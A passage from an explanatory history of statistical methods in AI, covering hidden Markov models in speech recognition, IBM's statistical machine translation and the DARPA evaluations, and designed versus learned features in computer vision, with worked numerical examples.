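The comparison with Hearsay-II is more informative, because the two Carnegie Mellon systems shared a task and their first stages of sound analysis. Erman and colleagues, who had built Hearsay-II, thought Harpy was more accurate partly because its efficient network let it consider more alternatives at once. But they also pointed out that Harpy had better rules for the junctions between words, and that its developers had debugged and tuned it much more. Reddy even thought Hearsay-I's organisation could have met the targets with the phonetic knowledge available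 by the end. The results are therefore only moderate evidence that a single network was better than cooperating modules, and they are not evidence that putting probabilities on the network's steps helped, since Harpy had none.

ARPA had not settled the details of the tests in advance, and some of its managers believed the programme had failed. The programme ended without the planned second phase, and ARPA did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984.

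### Choosing the most probable words

Unlike ARPA's contractors, Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM wanted to transcribe speech with little help from a narrow task or an artificial grammar. Its recogniser therefore needed a general way to weigh the sound against what people are likely to say, and the noisy-channel formulation provides one.

For a sequence of words W, Bayes' rule gives

P(W | sound) = P(sound | W) × P(W) / P(sound)

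As in the choice between "lunch" and "launch", the recogniser can ignore P(sound) and choose

best W = the W that maximises P(sound | W) × P(W)

Both factors are hard to compute. P(sound | W) has to account for people saying the same word at different speeds and in different ways. P(W) requires a probability even for sentences that nobody has recorded. There are also too many candidates to try one by one, since a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10²¹ sequences of seven words.

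Hidden Markov models deal with P(sound | W). Leonard Baum and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US government, developed their theory in the late 1960s. The simpler Markov chain is much older, and Andrei Markov himself had used it to model sequences of letters in Russian. A hidden Markov model consists of

- a set of states, with a probability of starting in each
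- for each state, the probability of moving to every other state or staying put
- for each state, the probability of every possible observation.

The next state depends only on the current state, and so does the observation. An outsider sees the observations but not the states.

In a typical speech recogniser of the 1980s, each phoneme had a model with three states, roughly for its beginning, middle and end. Every 10 milliseconds, the program took a short frame of sound and reduced it to the nearest of perhaps 256 stored frequency patterns, which became the model's observation. If a speaker drew out a vowel, the model stayed longer in the same state. A chain of phoneme models made a word and a chain of word models made a sentence, so the whole recogniser was one very large hidden Markov model. The search for the most probable sequence of states also found the boundaries between phonemes,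 so nobody had to cut the recording into phonemes first.

### A search by hand

The usual search method is the Viterbi algorithm. Suppose a model has two states, the sounds *s* and *ee*, and is equally likely to start in either. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.8 and switches with probability 0.2. An *s* frame registers as a hiss with probability 0.8 and as a hum with probability 0.2. For an *ee* frame, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7.

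The recording has three frames: hum, hiss, hum. A program that classified each frame separately would output *ee*, *s*, *ee*. The Viterbi algorithm instead calculates the probability of the best path to each state at each frame. For each possible previous state, it multiplies that state's best value by the probability of the move and the probability of the new observation, then keeps the larger result.

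| Frame | Ending in *ee* | Ending in *s* |
|---|---|---|
| 1: hum | 0.5 × 0.7 = **0.35** | 0.5 × 0.2 = **0.10** |
| 2: hiss | from *ee*: 0.35 × 0.8 × 0.3 = **0.084**; from *s*: 0.10 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.006 | from *ee*: 0.35 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.056; from *s*: 0.10 × 0.8 × 0.8 = **0.064** |
| 3: hum | from *ee*: 0.084 × 0.8 × 0.7 = **0.047**; from *s*: 0.064 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.009 | from *ee*: 0.084 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.003; from *s*: 0.064 × 0.8 × 0.2 = **0.010** |

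The highest value in the last row is 0.047, for *ee*. It came from *ee* in frame 2, which came from *ee* in frame 1, so the best path is *ee*, *ee*, *ee*. The frame-by-frame answer has a probability of only 0.008, about a sixth as much, because the hiss in the middle frame doesn't make up for two improbable switches.

In symbols, if V(t, j) is the probability of the best path that ends in state j at frame t, then

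V(t, j) = max over i of [V(t − 1, i) × P(j | i)] × P(observation t | j)

This works because the next state depends only on the current one. Once two paths meet in the same state, whatever follows is equally probable for both, so the algorithm can discard the less probable path. One second of speech has 100 frames and therefore 2¹⁰⁰ possible paths through a two-state model, or about 10³⁰. The algorithm needs only four comparisons per frame, or about 400 in total. Baker wrote that an equation of this form and a second one for tracing back the best path "represent the entire recognition process".

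### How training sets the probabilities

The probabilities in the example are invented. A real recogniser has to learn them from recordings in which nobody has marked which state produced each frame. The standard solution, the Baum-Welch algorithm, starts with rough values, uses them to estimate how likely each state is at each frame, and treats these estimates as fractional counts.

In the two-state model, the eight possible paths for hum, hiss, hum have a total probability of 0.090. The four with *s* in the middle account for 0.036 of this, or 40 percent, so the algorithm counts the middle frame as 0.4 of an *s* and 0.6 of an *ee*. The same calculation counts each of the other two frames as about 0.75 of an *ee*. In total, *ee* has about 2.09 frames, of which 0.6 are a hiss, and *s* has the other 0.91, of which 0.4 are a hiss. The new probability of a hiss in *ee* is 0.6 / 2.09 = 0.29,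 slightly below the old 0.3. For *s* it is 0.4 / 0.91 = 0.44, well below the old 0.8. That fall is so large only because three frames are very little data. Real training adds up the counts over all the recordings before changing any probabilities.

The algorithm re-estimates the probabilities of moving between states in the same way, then repeats the procedure with the new values. Each round makes the training recordings at least as probable under the model as before. The algorithm can settle on values that are better than any nearby values but not the best overall, so the result depends on the starting values. Developers typically needed about five rounds.

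The recordings needed only a written transcript and a dictionary of pronunciations, which removed most of the manual work of locating sounds in them. Paul points out that researchers still had to rely on their knowledge of speech to choose a model's form, such as the number of states and the permitted moves between them, because they had no automatic way to do so.

### IBM's language model and perplexity

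For P(W), the IBM group used counts of words in text. A trigram model, for example, predicts each word from the two before it:

P(lunch | time for) = count of "time for lunch" / count of "time for"

If "time for" occurs 2,000 times in the text and "lunch" follows 60 times, the probability of "lunch" after "time for" is 0.03. The program multiplies such probabilities to get the probability of a whole sentence. Many good three-word sequences never occur in the training text and would get a probability of zero, so developers mix in the counts for pairs and single words.

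Such a model ignores almost everything linguists know about sentences. In "the keys to the old cabinet are", the verb is plural because of "keys", which lies far outside a two-word window. Reddy and his co-authors reply that using a Markov model does not require believing that language is a Markov process. If some fact about earlier words matters, the designer can build it into the states. A trigram model does this by having one state for each pair of words, which means a million states for a vocabulary of 1,000. In practice, this approach is limited because the number of states grows very quickly as more history is included.

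The group also needed a way to measure how much a language model helps. Vocabulary size is misleading, because 1,000 words are easy to recognise if only ten of them can follow at any point. The IBM researchers used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words among which the recogniser has to choose. For a test text of M words,

perplexity = P(w₁ w₂ … w_M)^(−1/M)

Suppose the model gives the four words of a test sentence the probabilities 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, predicting each word is as hard as choosing among four equally likely words. If all words are always equally likely, perplexity equals the size of the vocabulary. As a rule of thumb, error rates grow with the square root of perplexity, so a language model that cuts perplexity to a quarter halves the errors.

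Pierce was right that listeners depend on expectations, but simple counts provided useful expectations about general text without anything like a native speaker's intelligence.

### When the method won

Hidden Markov models took more than ten years to spread, and early versions were too slow to be practical. James Baker and his wife Janet moved to IBM in 1975, where their program for a 1,000-word vocabulary took about an hour to decode a single sentence. Few other laboratories used the models until 1980, when researchers from the Institute for Defense Analyses explained them at a workshop. AT&T and Bolt Beranek and Newman then adopted the models. Soon after DARPA's new programme began in 1984, the models proved better than the alternatives.

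The groups in that programme tested their systems on the same recordings every six to nine months, at first using sentences about naval resources with a 1,000-word vocabulary. According to *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*, word error rates fell by a factor of five in five years. Using a separate model for each phoneme in each context cut errors by about half. The vowel in "grey", for example, had different probabilities from the one in "whales". Measuring how the sound changes from one frame to the next also cut errors by about half.

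Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx, completed in 1987, was the first system to recognise continuous speech with a large vocabulary from people whose voices were not in its training data. Its developers achieved this mainly by training hidden Markov models on recordings of many speakers. ARPA's 1971 task had been easier because it allowed tuning for each speaker. For the same amount of training speech, word error rates were typically about four times higher for new speakers than for the speaker who had provided the recordings.

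Makhoul, Jelinek and colleagues, in *White Paper on Spoken Language Systems*, summarised the state of the field in 1989:

| Task | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 words, mainly digits, any speaker | Below 1% |
| 1,000 words, continuous speech, perplexity 60 | 5–10% |
| 20,000 words with a pause after each, known speaker, perplexity 200 | 5% |

Sphinx belonged to the second group, and IBM's dictation system Tangora to the third. Harpy's word error rate in 1976 was only 3 percent, but its grammar allowed far fewer sentences and its developers had tuned it to each speaker with 20 training sentences, so the table does not show a decline. Makhoul and colleagues credited the field's recent advances "almost exclusively" to models that programs could train automatically.

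Everyday dictation took until 1997, when Dragon Systems, a company founded by the Bakers, released a program for continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. Hidden Markov models still dominated speech recognition in 2009, when *Research Developments and Directions in Speech Recognition and Understanding, Part 1*, by Janet Baker, Deng, Glass and colleagues, described statistical methods as the field's most significant paradigm shift.

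### The phonetics that stayed

Jelinek famously joked that his recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. Accounts differ on the wording, and KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program* dates the remark to a talk in December 1988. The joke should not be taken literally, because IBM's own recogniser, as Baker described it in 1975, included a dictionary of phonemes and statistical rules for how pronunciations vary, along with its model of word sequences.

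Later systems kept much the same knowledge. Developers still represented words as sequences of phonemes, and they modelled each phoneme separately in different contexts because phoneticians had shown that neighbouring sounds affect each other. Where they had too few examples of a context, they could group it with others by phonetic category, such as whether the speaker makes a sound with the lips or the teeth. They also drew on research on hearing, measuring the frequencies in each frame on the mel scale, which, like the inner ear, separates low frequencies more finely than high ones.

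Researchers no longer needed the large body of hand-written rules for dividing the signal into segments and labelling them, because training the model now did this automatically. Someone still had to write the pronunciation dictionary, but *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* notes that this took only minimal training in phonetics.

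## Translation learned from parallel text

In the late 1980s, Peter Brown, Robert Mercer and colleagues in IBM's speech group began to apply the group's methods to translation. Their first paper drew a hostile review in 1988. The introduction to a talk, *Twenty Years of Bitext* (Brown and Mercer, 2013), traces Google Translate and Microsoft Translator to this work.

### French as garbled English

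The group kept the noisy-channel formula and put a French sentence F in the place of the sound:

best E = the English sentence E that maximises P(F | E) × P(E)

IBM already knew how to build the second factor, a language model of English, because it is the same whether the input is speech or French. The first factor, the translation model, was new.

Taken literally, the formula means that French speakers think in English and translate before they speak. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues admitted that this is "fanciful at best" in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (1993), but they had a practical reason for not estimating P(E | F) directly. Their translation models could identify which words belonged in a translation but were bad at ordering them, and gave much of their probability to jumbled sentences. A direct model with this fault would produce jumbled English. The fault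 does little harm in the reversed formula because the French sentence is given and the language model gives a low probability to jumbled English.

*A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1990) tested how well a language model can put words in order. The researchers shuffled the words in each of 38 English sentences of up to ten words, then used a trigram model to look for the most probable order. The model restored 24 sentences exactly and reordered another eight in a way that kept their meaning. One of the six failures was "In our missions research organization has two."

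The translation model needed parallel text. Canadian law requires the proceedings of parliament, known as Hansards, to appear in both English and French, and IBM obtained about 100 million words of the English text along with the corresponding French. A program paired the sentences by comparing their lengths, without looking at the words. It found about three million pairs, roughly 99 percent of which were correctly matched.

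### Two sentence pairs by hand

A sentence pair does not show which word translates which. The IBM group therefore estimated this matching, called a word alignment, by adapting the Baum-Welch algorithm and its fractional counts from speech recognition.

Suppose the whole collection consists of two pairs, "la maison" / "the house" and "la fleur" / "the flower". A reader who knows neither language can guess that *la* means "the", because both words occur in both pairs, and that *maison* therefore means "house". Model 1, the simplest of IBM's models, calculates the same matches. It ignores word order and stores a probability t(e | f) for each English word e and French word f. The full model also has an empty word for words with no counterpart, which this example doesn't need.

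At the start all three English words are equally likely as translations of any French word, so every value is 1/3. In the first pair, "the" is therefore as likely to come from *la* as from *maison*, and the algorithm credits half a count to each. It splits "house" in the same way, and then both words of the second pair. *La* collects half a count of "the" from each pair, plus half a count of "house" and half a count of "flower":

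t(the | la) = 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5

*Maison* has half a count each of "the" and "house", so both of its probabilities are also 0.5.

In the second round, "the" still splits evenly, since *la* and *maison* both give it 0.5. But "house" now has a probability of 0.5 given *maison* and only 0.25 given *la*, so *maison* receives two thirds of its count and *la* one third. "Flower" splits the same way between *fleur* and *la*. The new values are

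t(the | la) = 1 / (1 + 1/3 + 1/3) = 0.6

t(house | maison) = (2/3) / (2/3 + 1/2) ≈ 0.57

| Round | the, given *la* | house, given *la* | the, given *maison* | house, given *maison* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

With more rounds, the values in the first and last columns approach 1 and those in the other two approach 0. IBM's formula uses the probabilities of French words given English ones. The example is symmetrical, so exchanging the languages gives the same figures.

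The share of an English word e that the algorithm credits to a French word f is t(e | f) divided by the sum of t(e | f′) over all the French words f′ in the sentence. Two sentences of 20 words have 20²⁰ (about 10²⁶) possible alignments if each English word comes from one French word. Model 1 treats the origins of the English words as independent of one another, so the algorithm needs only 400 shares. Brown and his co-authors proved that Model 1 has a single best solution, which the algorithm approaches from any starting values that contain no zeros.

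### What the later models added

Model 1 assigns the same probability to "the house" and "house the", and it does not model how one word often becomes two in translation. Four more models dealt with such problems one at a time.

| Model | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The probability that a word in one position matches a word in another | Words near the start of one sentence usually match words near the start of the other |
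| 3 | Fertility, the number of French words that an English word produces | "Not" usually produces two, *ne* and *pas* |
| 4 | Positions that depend on the previous word placed and on the kinds of words involved | A French noun usually comes before its modifier |
| 5 | A ban on impossible arrangements | Models 3 and 4 can put two words in the same position |

Model 4 sorts the words of each language into 50 classes, which another statistical program forms automatically. After training, it put a French word like *développement* directly before the translation of a word like "government's" with a probability of 0.80, and directly after it with a probability of 0.02. A linguist would have written a rule for this, as for "green witch".

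The results for Models 2 to 5 depend on the starting values, as they do for hidden Markov models, so the researchers trained the models in sequence and started each from the results of an earlier one. With 1.8 million sentence pairs, they began with 2.4 billion combinations of an English and a French word, all equally likely as translations. Only about 1 percent of these combinations occurred in any sentence pair. At the end of training, 1.7 million were left, an average of 39 French words for each English word. The program ran in less than 100 megabytes of memory, which a good personal workstation had in 1993.

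In an early experiment, the algorithm learned translations that closely reflected its source text. It gave *bravo* a probability of 0.992 as the translation of "hear". English-speaking members of the Canadian parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking members shout "Bravo!", and the algorithm had learned that one "hear" usually produces *bravo* and the other produces nothing. This translation is correct for parliamentary debates but wrong nearly everywhere else.

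### From a pilot test to Candide

The first translation test, in 1990, used a vocabulary of 1,000 English words and 73 new French sentences from the Hansards. Four translations matched the official version exactly, and 35 (48 percent) were reasonable. A typical failure was "You need of the whole benefits available" for a sentence that meant "You need all the help you can get". Correcting all the output took 776 keystrokes, and typing the official translations from scratch would have taken 1,916.

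The group then built a full French-English system, Candide, which Berger, Brown and colleagues described in *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (1994). Training used 2.2 million sentence pairs and took about 3,600 hours of processor time, or ten days on 15 machines. On a test of 100 short Hansard sentences, Candide translated 45 correctly in 1992 and 62 in 1993. Only 5 percent of its errors occurred because the search missed the most probable sentence. In the rest, the models gave a wrong translation the highest probability.

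By this time IBM was using a good deal of linguistics. The early models had treated *va*, *vais* and *vont*, all forms of the verb *aller* ("to go"), as unrelated words, so nothing the program learned about one helped with the others. Candide replaced such forms with the infinitive and a tense marker. It used rules to translate names and numbers. Before training, it rewrote English to look more like French, so that "my aunt's pen" became roughly "pen 's my aunt", matching the word order of *le stylo de ma tante*. The one-page project summary *Candide*, by Della Pietra and Della Pietra, describes the project's philosophy as combining statistics from bilingual text with "linguistic knowledge provided by human experts".

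### The DARPA tests of 1992 to 1994

DARPA paid for Candide and two other research systems. Pangloss, built by three universities, translated Spanish using mainly linguistic and world knowledge. Lingstat, built by the Bakers' company Dragon Systems, translated Japanese using both statistics and linguistics. From 1992, DARPA tested all three against commercial programs and human translators. Developers helped design the tests, and Peter Brown and Jim Baker helped write the evaluation plan, *Machine Translation Evaluation Methodology* (Baker, Brown and colleagues, 1992).

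The organisers soon abandoned their first two methods. In one, translators put English newspaper articles into French, the systems translated them back, and readers answered questions about the content. If a reader got an answer wrong, nobody could tell whether the machine or the first translator had caused the error. The other used a panel of professional translators, who were hard to recruit and needed 26 minutes per passage. *Evaluation of Machine Translation* (White, O'Connell and Carlson, 1993) found that people who knew only English could rate a passage in 15 minutes and that their ratings separated the systems more clearly.

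These judges rated fluency and adequacy on scales from 1 to 5. For fluency, they rated the English of each sentence of the output without seeing any other version. For adequacy, they compared the output with an expert translation that the organisers had divided into fragments, and rated how much of each fragment's meaning was present. In one example, from the slides *MT Evaluation* (2001), the expert wrote "Reporters had received a program of the service", and the machine produced "The journalists had receipt a program of the ceremony", which conveys most of the meaning in poor English.

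In 1993, eleven judges rated translations of 22 French texts, 14 about company mergers and the rest general news. The organisers also rescored the 1992 output with the new method, so the two years are comparable. They divided the ratings by five, so scores can range from 0.2 to 1.

| | Fluency 1992 | Fluency 1993 | Adequacy 1992 | Adequacy 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candide | .511 | .580 | .575 | .670 |
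| Systran | .466 | .540 | .686 | .743 |
| Human translators | – | .833 | – | .840 |
| Human translators using Candide | .819 | .838 | .837 | .850 |

Candide produced better English than Systran, but Systran, which used hand-written rules, scored higher on adequacy, by .111 in 1992 and .073 in 1993. White and O'Connell report in *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* that Systran also scored higher on a 1993 comprehension test, with .813 to Candide's .729. This pattern is what one would expect if Candide's language model was better than its translation model. Both programs were far behind the human translators, even though the translators were novices.

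With Candide's help, the translators took about 63 percent of the time they needed alone, and the quality of their work did not suffer. ALPAC's translators had saved no time overall by editing machine output. But the IBM tool also included a dictionary and a text editor. White, O'Connell and O'Mara concluded in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* that such figures depended too much on the translator's skill and the software around the system, and the organisers dropped this part of the test.

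In January 1994, 30 judges rated new texts, and the organisers changed the scale so that the lowest possible score was 0. Candide scored .524 for fluency and .638 for adequacy. Its 1993 scores would have been about .48 and .59 on this scale, so it had probably improved again, although the texts and judges were different. XLT, a commercial program, was the best French system on both measures, with .554 and .786.

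The largest test followed later that year, with 100 French news texts. *Extending the BLEU MT Evaluation Method with Frequency Weightings* (Babych and Hartley, 2004) gives the average scores. Systran now led Candide on both measures, with .508 to .455 for fluency and .789 to .677 for adequacy. Candide had the lowest adequacy of the four programs listed. In one sentence about company directors, Systran called them "heads of undertaking", which is clumsy but understandable, and Candide called them "counts of company". *Automatically predicting MT systems rankings compatible with Fluency, Adequacy or Informativeness scores* (Rajman and Hartley, 2001) ranked the systems in the same test, and human translations came first on both measures.

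The statistical method had not beaten the best rule-based programs by 1994. But Candide was only in its fifth year, while Systran's developers had been adding to it since the 1960s. Candide had also learned mainly from parliamentary debates, but the tests used news. By then Brown and Mercer had left IBM for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies.

### From words to phrases

Brown and his colleagues had already noted in 1990 that their model could not treat two English words as a unit, which was one of its main weaknesses. French *aller* means "to go", but the model had to generate *aller* from "go" alone and nothing from "to". Phrase-based translation, which several groups developed around 2000, solved this by storing translations of word sequences.

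A phrase here is any sequence of words, even one that linguists would not call a phrase. To collect phrases, a program first aligns the words in each sentence pair, usually with the IBM models. It then extracts every pair of sequences in which no word is aligned to a word outside the pair. In "la maison verte" / "the green house", "la" is aligned to "the", "maison" to "house" and "verte" to "green". The program extracts these three single-word pairs, "maison verte" / "green house", and the whole expression. It cannot extract a translation for "la maison", because the shortest English sequence containing both "the" and "house" also contains "green", which is aligned to "verte".

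The probability of a phrase pair comes from counting. If the program extracted "green house" 40 times, and 30 of those times with "maison verte", then

P(maison verte | green house) = 30 / 40 = 0.75

To translate, the program divides the French sentence into phrases, looks up each one, and tries different orders of the English results. Several scores decide between the candidates:

total = a × log P(phrases) + b × log P(E) − c × (amount of reordering)

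When a and b are 1 and c is 0, this is the logarithm of the noisy-channel formula. In practice, developers used a program to find the weights whose translations of a separate set of sentences scored highest on an automatic metric such as BLEU.

Translating by phrases solved many problems of word choice and local word order at once. Systran's staff had to enter *d'autre part* for "on the other hand" manually, but a phrase-based program learns such an expression if it occurs often enough in the parallel text. However, the program learns nothing general. Examples of "maison verte" do not help it order the words of "voiture verte" ("green car"). For that, it needs the second phrase in its table or help from the language model.

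Rule-based systems remained competitive for a while. Koehn (2025), in *20 Years of WMT*, recalls an "early battle of methods" at the 2006 contest, which included the rule-based Systran and several kinds of statistical system. For at least one language pair, human judges ranked Systran among the best on texts other than parliamentary debates, although its automatic scores were low.

### Google and two trillion words

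Franz Och, who had helped develop phrase-based translation, joined Google in 2004. In 2005 he gave an invited talk at a workshop on parallel text. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes his main slide as a bar chart of translation quality against the number of words used to train the language model. Quality rose with every bar. The last bar showed a system that had learned from more than a trillion words on over a thousand processor cores and was far ahead of anything published. According to the paper, the audience was "visibly shaken", because years of research suddenly seemed irrelevant. This account of their reaction relies on the memory of one co-author who was there, but the chart survives.

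Google had improved the language model, the part of the system that needs no parallel text and can be trained on any English text, including much of the web. In 2007, Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google described language models trained on up to two trillion words, about 20,000 times as much English as IBM had obtained from the Hansards. To work at that scale, they simplified the mathematics. If a five-word sequence never occurred in the text, the program dropped the first word, looked up the remaining four, and multiplied the result by 0.4. The researchers named this method "stupid backoff". Its scores are not true probabilities, since they do not add up to 1, but with enough text it worked almost as well as much more careful methods.

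Each doubling of the text raised the translation score by roughly the same amount, so each further gain of that size required twice as much new text as the one before. Going from one billion words to two trillion takes about 11 doublings, and the last one requires about a trillion new words.

Google's public translation service had relied on Systran for most languages. In 2006 Google introduced its own statistical system for Arabic and English, and in 2007 it stopped using Systran for the remaining languages. Large commercial systems led the public rankings for translation into English for several years. In 2013 a university group with modest hardware beat them convincingly, helped by a free program that stored large language models efficiently.

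### Adding grammar back

Phrase-based systems handle long-distance reordering badly. A German verb often comes at the end of a clause, many words away from its English position, and a stored phrase is unlikely to cover that distance. Many researchers therefore tried to add syntax to the statistical models. Some used an automatic parser to move the German verb into its English position before translation. Others had the program learn phrases with gaps, so that "X verte" becomes "green X" for any noun X. This is close to the linguists' old rule, but with a probability attached. A third group had the program learn rules for building English grammatical trees from foreign words.

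These methods often helped when parallel text was scarce. Saphra and colleagues write that Google tested the promising ones at full scale, but that its statistical system was still a "phrase-based lookup table" when neural networks replaced it in 2016. They judge that this line of work produced "no lasting inventions based on syntax or semantics". A likely reason is that more data supplied much of what the grammar had added. With enough text, the phrase table contains "voiture verte", and a large language model already scores "green car" above "car green".

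The evidence for this is mostly the behaviour of one company, Google, which also had to translate huge amounts of text quickly and cheaply. Google might have rejected a slightly better method only because the method was much slower. Its experience is also a poor guide to languages without the large amounts of parallel text that made syntax unnecessary.

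## Computer vision from designed features to learned ones

Around 2008, while Google's translation system was learning phrases from parallel text, object-recognition programs also learned from examples, but only in their later steps. They learned from labelled photographs how to tell a bicycle from a dog, but researchers still designed the visual features, the measurements used to make that decision. Zitnick sums up the period as "25 years of feature designing" in *The Dark Ages*, a set of lecture slides on the history of object recognition.

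### A photograph becomes a thousand counts

Suppose a recogniser of that time has to label a 500-by-500-pixel photograph of a bicycle. It first looks for distinctive points, such as small blobs that are darker or lighter than their surroundings. In *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*, Lowe (2004) found about 2,000 such points in a typical image of this size. The recogniser then describes the patch around each point using Lowe's method, SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform).

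SIFT measures the directions of edges. At each spot in the patch, the program compares the neighbouring pixels. If the pixel on the right is 30 units brighter than the one on the left, and the pixel above is 40 units brighter than the one below, then

strength = √(30² + 40²) = 50

direction = arctan(40 / 30) ≈ 53 degrees

SIFT sorts directions into eight bins, 45 degrees apart. Since 53 degrees lies between two bins, the program adds about 41 of the 50 units to the bin for 45 degrees and 9 to the bin for 90 degrees. It divides the patch into a 4 × 4 grid of squares and keeps separate totals for each square, so a patch becomes 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers.

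Lowe designed these numbers to stay nearly the same when the picture changes in ways that do not matter. Extra brightness cancels out because the program uses only differences between pixels. Higher contrast makes no difference either, because the program rescales the 128 numbers to a fixed overall size. It also measures directions relative to the patch's main direction, so turning the picture has little effect. An edge can move a little within its square without changing the totals much. A model of cells in the visual cortex inspired this idea. Lowe chose the remaining details by experiment, and found that more squares or more directions made matching worse in difficult cases.

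The next step is to group the patches into a visual vocabulary. In *Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints*, Csurka, Dance and colleagues extracted about 640,000 patches from 1,776 photographs and used a sample of them to form 1,000 groups. Their clustering program started with arbitrary group centres, then repeatedly assigned each patch to the nearest centre and moved each centre to the average of its patches. The groups are called visual words, although they need not correspond to anything a person would name, such as a wheel.

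The recogniser assigns each patch in the bicycle photograph to its nearest visual word and counts how often each word occurs. The resulting list of 1,000 counts represents the photograph. It does not record where the patches were, just as word counts do not record the order of the words in a text.

A classifier turns the counts into a label. A simple one gives each visual word a weight and computes

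score = w₁ × n₁ + w₂ × n₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀ × n₁₀₀₀ + b

where n₁ is the count of the first word, w₁ is its weight and b is a constant. A word that occurs 30 times with a weight of 0.2 adds 6 to the bicycle score. A support vector machine, the most popular classifier at the time, chooses the weights so that bicycles score above zero and other photographs below it, with as wide a gap as possible. The recogniser has one such classifier for each category and picks the label with the highest score.

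The vocabulary and the weights come from data, and only the 128 measurements come from an expert. Csurka and colleagues also used a simpler classifier, based on Bayes' rule, to sort photographs into seven categories. It correctly labelled 80 percent of the trees, 73 percent of the bikes and only 44 percent of the buildings, and it mislabelled another 19 percent of the buildings as books.

According to Zitnick, SIFT worked for finding the same flat, textured object again, such as a CD cover, and for joining photographs into panoramas, but distinctive points were a poor basis for recognising categories. SIFT could match the printed details in two photographs of one CD cover, but two different bicycles may have few details in common to match.

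### Templates with movable parts

A pedestrian's clothes vary, but the outline is fairly constant. In *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005), Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs therefore described the whole image instead of selected points. Their features, known as HOG, count the edge directions in each cell of 8 × 8 pixels, grouped into nine bins, and adjust the counts for nearby contrast. A learned template weights each direction in each cell. The program tries this template at every position and size, and reports a person wherever the weighted sum is high enough. The method separated people from backgrounds almost perfectly on an existing set of pedestrian photographs, so Dalal and Triggs collected a harder set.

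A single rigid template fits poorly when someone bends or raises an arm. Fischler and Elschlager had proposed in 1973 to represent an object as parts connected by springs, but simpler methods usually did better on difficult photographs. Felzenszwalb, McAllester and Ramanan, in *A Discriminatively Trained, Multiscale, Deformable Part Model*, combined a coarse HOG template for the whole object with six finer templates for its parts. Each part has a preferred position and a penalty for moving away from it:

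score = match of whole object + sum over parts of the best (match of part − penalty)

Suppose the template for the head scores 5 at its preferred position and 8 slightly to the left, where the penalty is 2. The program places the head there and adds 6 to the total.

The training photographs had a box around each person but no labels for the parts. The program therefore placed the parts where they currently matched best, retrained the weights as if those placements were correct, and repeated the two steps. The Baum-Welch algorithm alternates in much the same way in speech recognition. Training took three to four hours per category on one processor.

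The researchers tested several versions on photographs of people from PASCAL, a yearly competition in object recognition. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and is high if a program finds most of the objects with few false alarms.

| Version | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Template for the whole body | .18 |
| The same, with its exact position adjusted during training | .24 |
| With finer parts in fixed positions | .27 |
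| With finer parts that can move | .34 |

The best earlier result was .19, so the model was a large improvement. But less than half of the gain over the simple template came from letting the parts move, and the rest came from better training and finer detail. On the 2007 PASCAL photographs, the model had the best score in ten of twenty categories, but its average precision ranged from .411 for bicycles to .062 for dogs.

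The group's long-term aim was a "visual grammar", in which parts consist of smaller parts and different objects can share parts. Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues wrote in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models* that moving towards such models without losing accuracy was surprisingly hard. They noted that simple models had often beaten sophisticated ones in speech recognition and translation too.

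### A convolutional network by hand

SIFT and HOG both apply small filters that respond to edges in different directions, favour the strongest response, and add up the results over an area. LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet (2010) point out in *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision* that this is very close to one stage of a convolutional network. The main differences are that a convolutional network learns its filters and has several stages.

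Here is a small image with a bright vertical line, and a 3 × 3 filter that responds to such lines:

```
Image               Filter
0  0  5  0  0  0    −1  2  −1
0  0  5  0  0  0    −1  2  −1
0  0  5  0  0  0    −1  2  −1
0  0  5  0  0  0
```

The program places the filter over the top left corner of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight above it and adds the products. Each row gives (−1 × 0) + (2 × 0) + (−1 × 5) = −5, so the total is −15. One step to the right, the line is under the middle of the filter, each row gives 10 and the total is 30. The filter fits into the image at four positions across and two down, so the output has two identical rows:

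```
−15  30  −15  0
−15  30  −15  0
```

This operation is called convolution. The network then turns negative values into zero, which leaves 0, 30, 0, 0 in each row. In the next step, called pooling, it divides the output into 2 × 2 blocks and keeps the largest value in each, which gives 30 for the left block and 0 for the right one. If the line moves one pixel to the left, each row becomes 30, 0, 0, 0, and pooling still gives 30 and 0, so the network detects the line without depending on its exact position. A larger shift would move the 30 into the other block.

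A real layer has many filters, each producing its own map of responses. The filters of the next layer take all these maps as input, so one of them can respond to a corner, where a vertical line meets a horizontal one. Later layers can respond to larger patterns, and the last layers combine these into a score for each label. A 3 × 3 filter does not need more weights for a larger image, because the program uses the same nine weights at every position.

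Training sets the weights, as in any neural network. The program starts from the error in the final scores and works backwards through the layers with the chain rule of calculus. This procedure, called backpropagation, shows which weights to change. If it shows that a value above 30 would reduce the error, the correction is to raise the three middle weights. Each multiplies a pixel of 5, so raising all three by 0.1 raises the total by 1.5. The other six multiply zeros, so changing them has no effect at that position. The program adds up these corrections over all positions and a batch of images before it adjusts the filter.

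### Good at cheques, weak on photographs

Around 1980, Fukushima's Neocognitron already alternated layers of filters with layers that tolerated small shifts, and the two kinds of layer resembled two types of cells in the visual cortex. But the network learned its filters one layer at a time and without labels, so nothing ensured that they helped identify objects. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues simplified the design and trained all the layers together by backpropagation.

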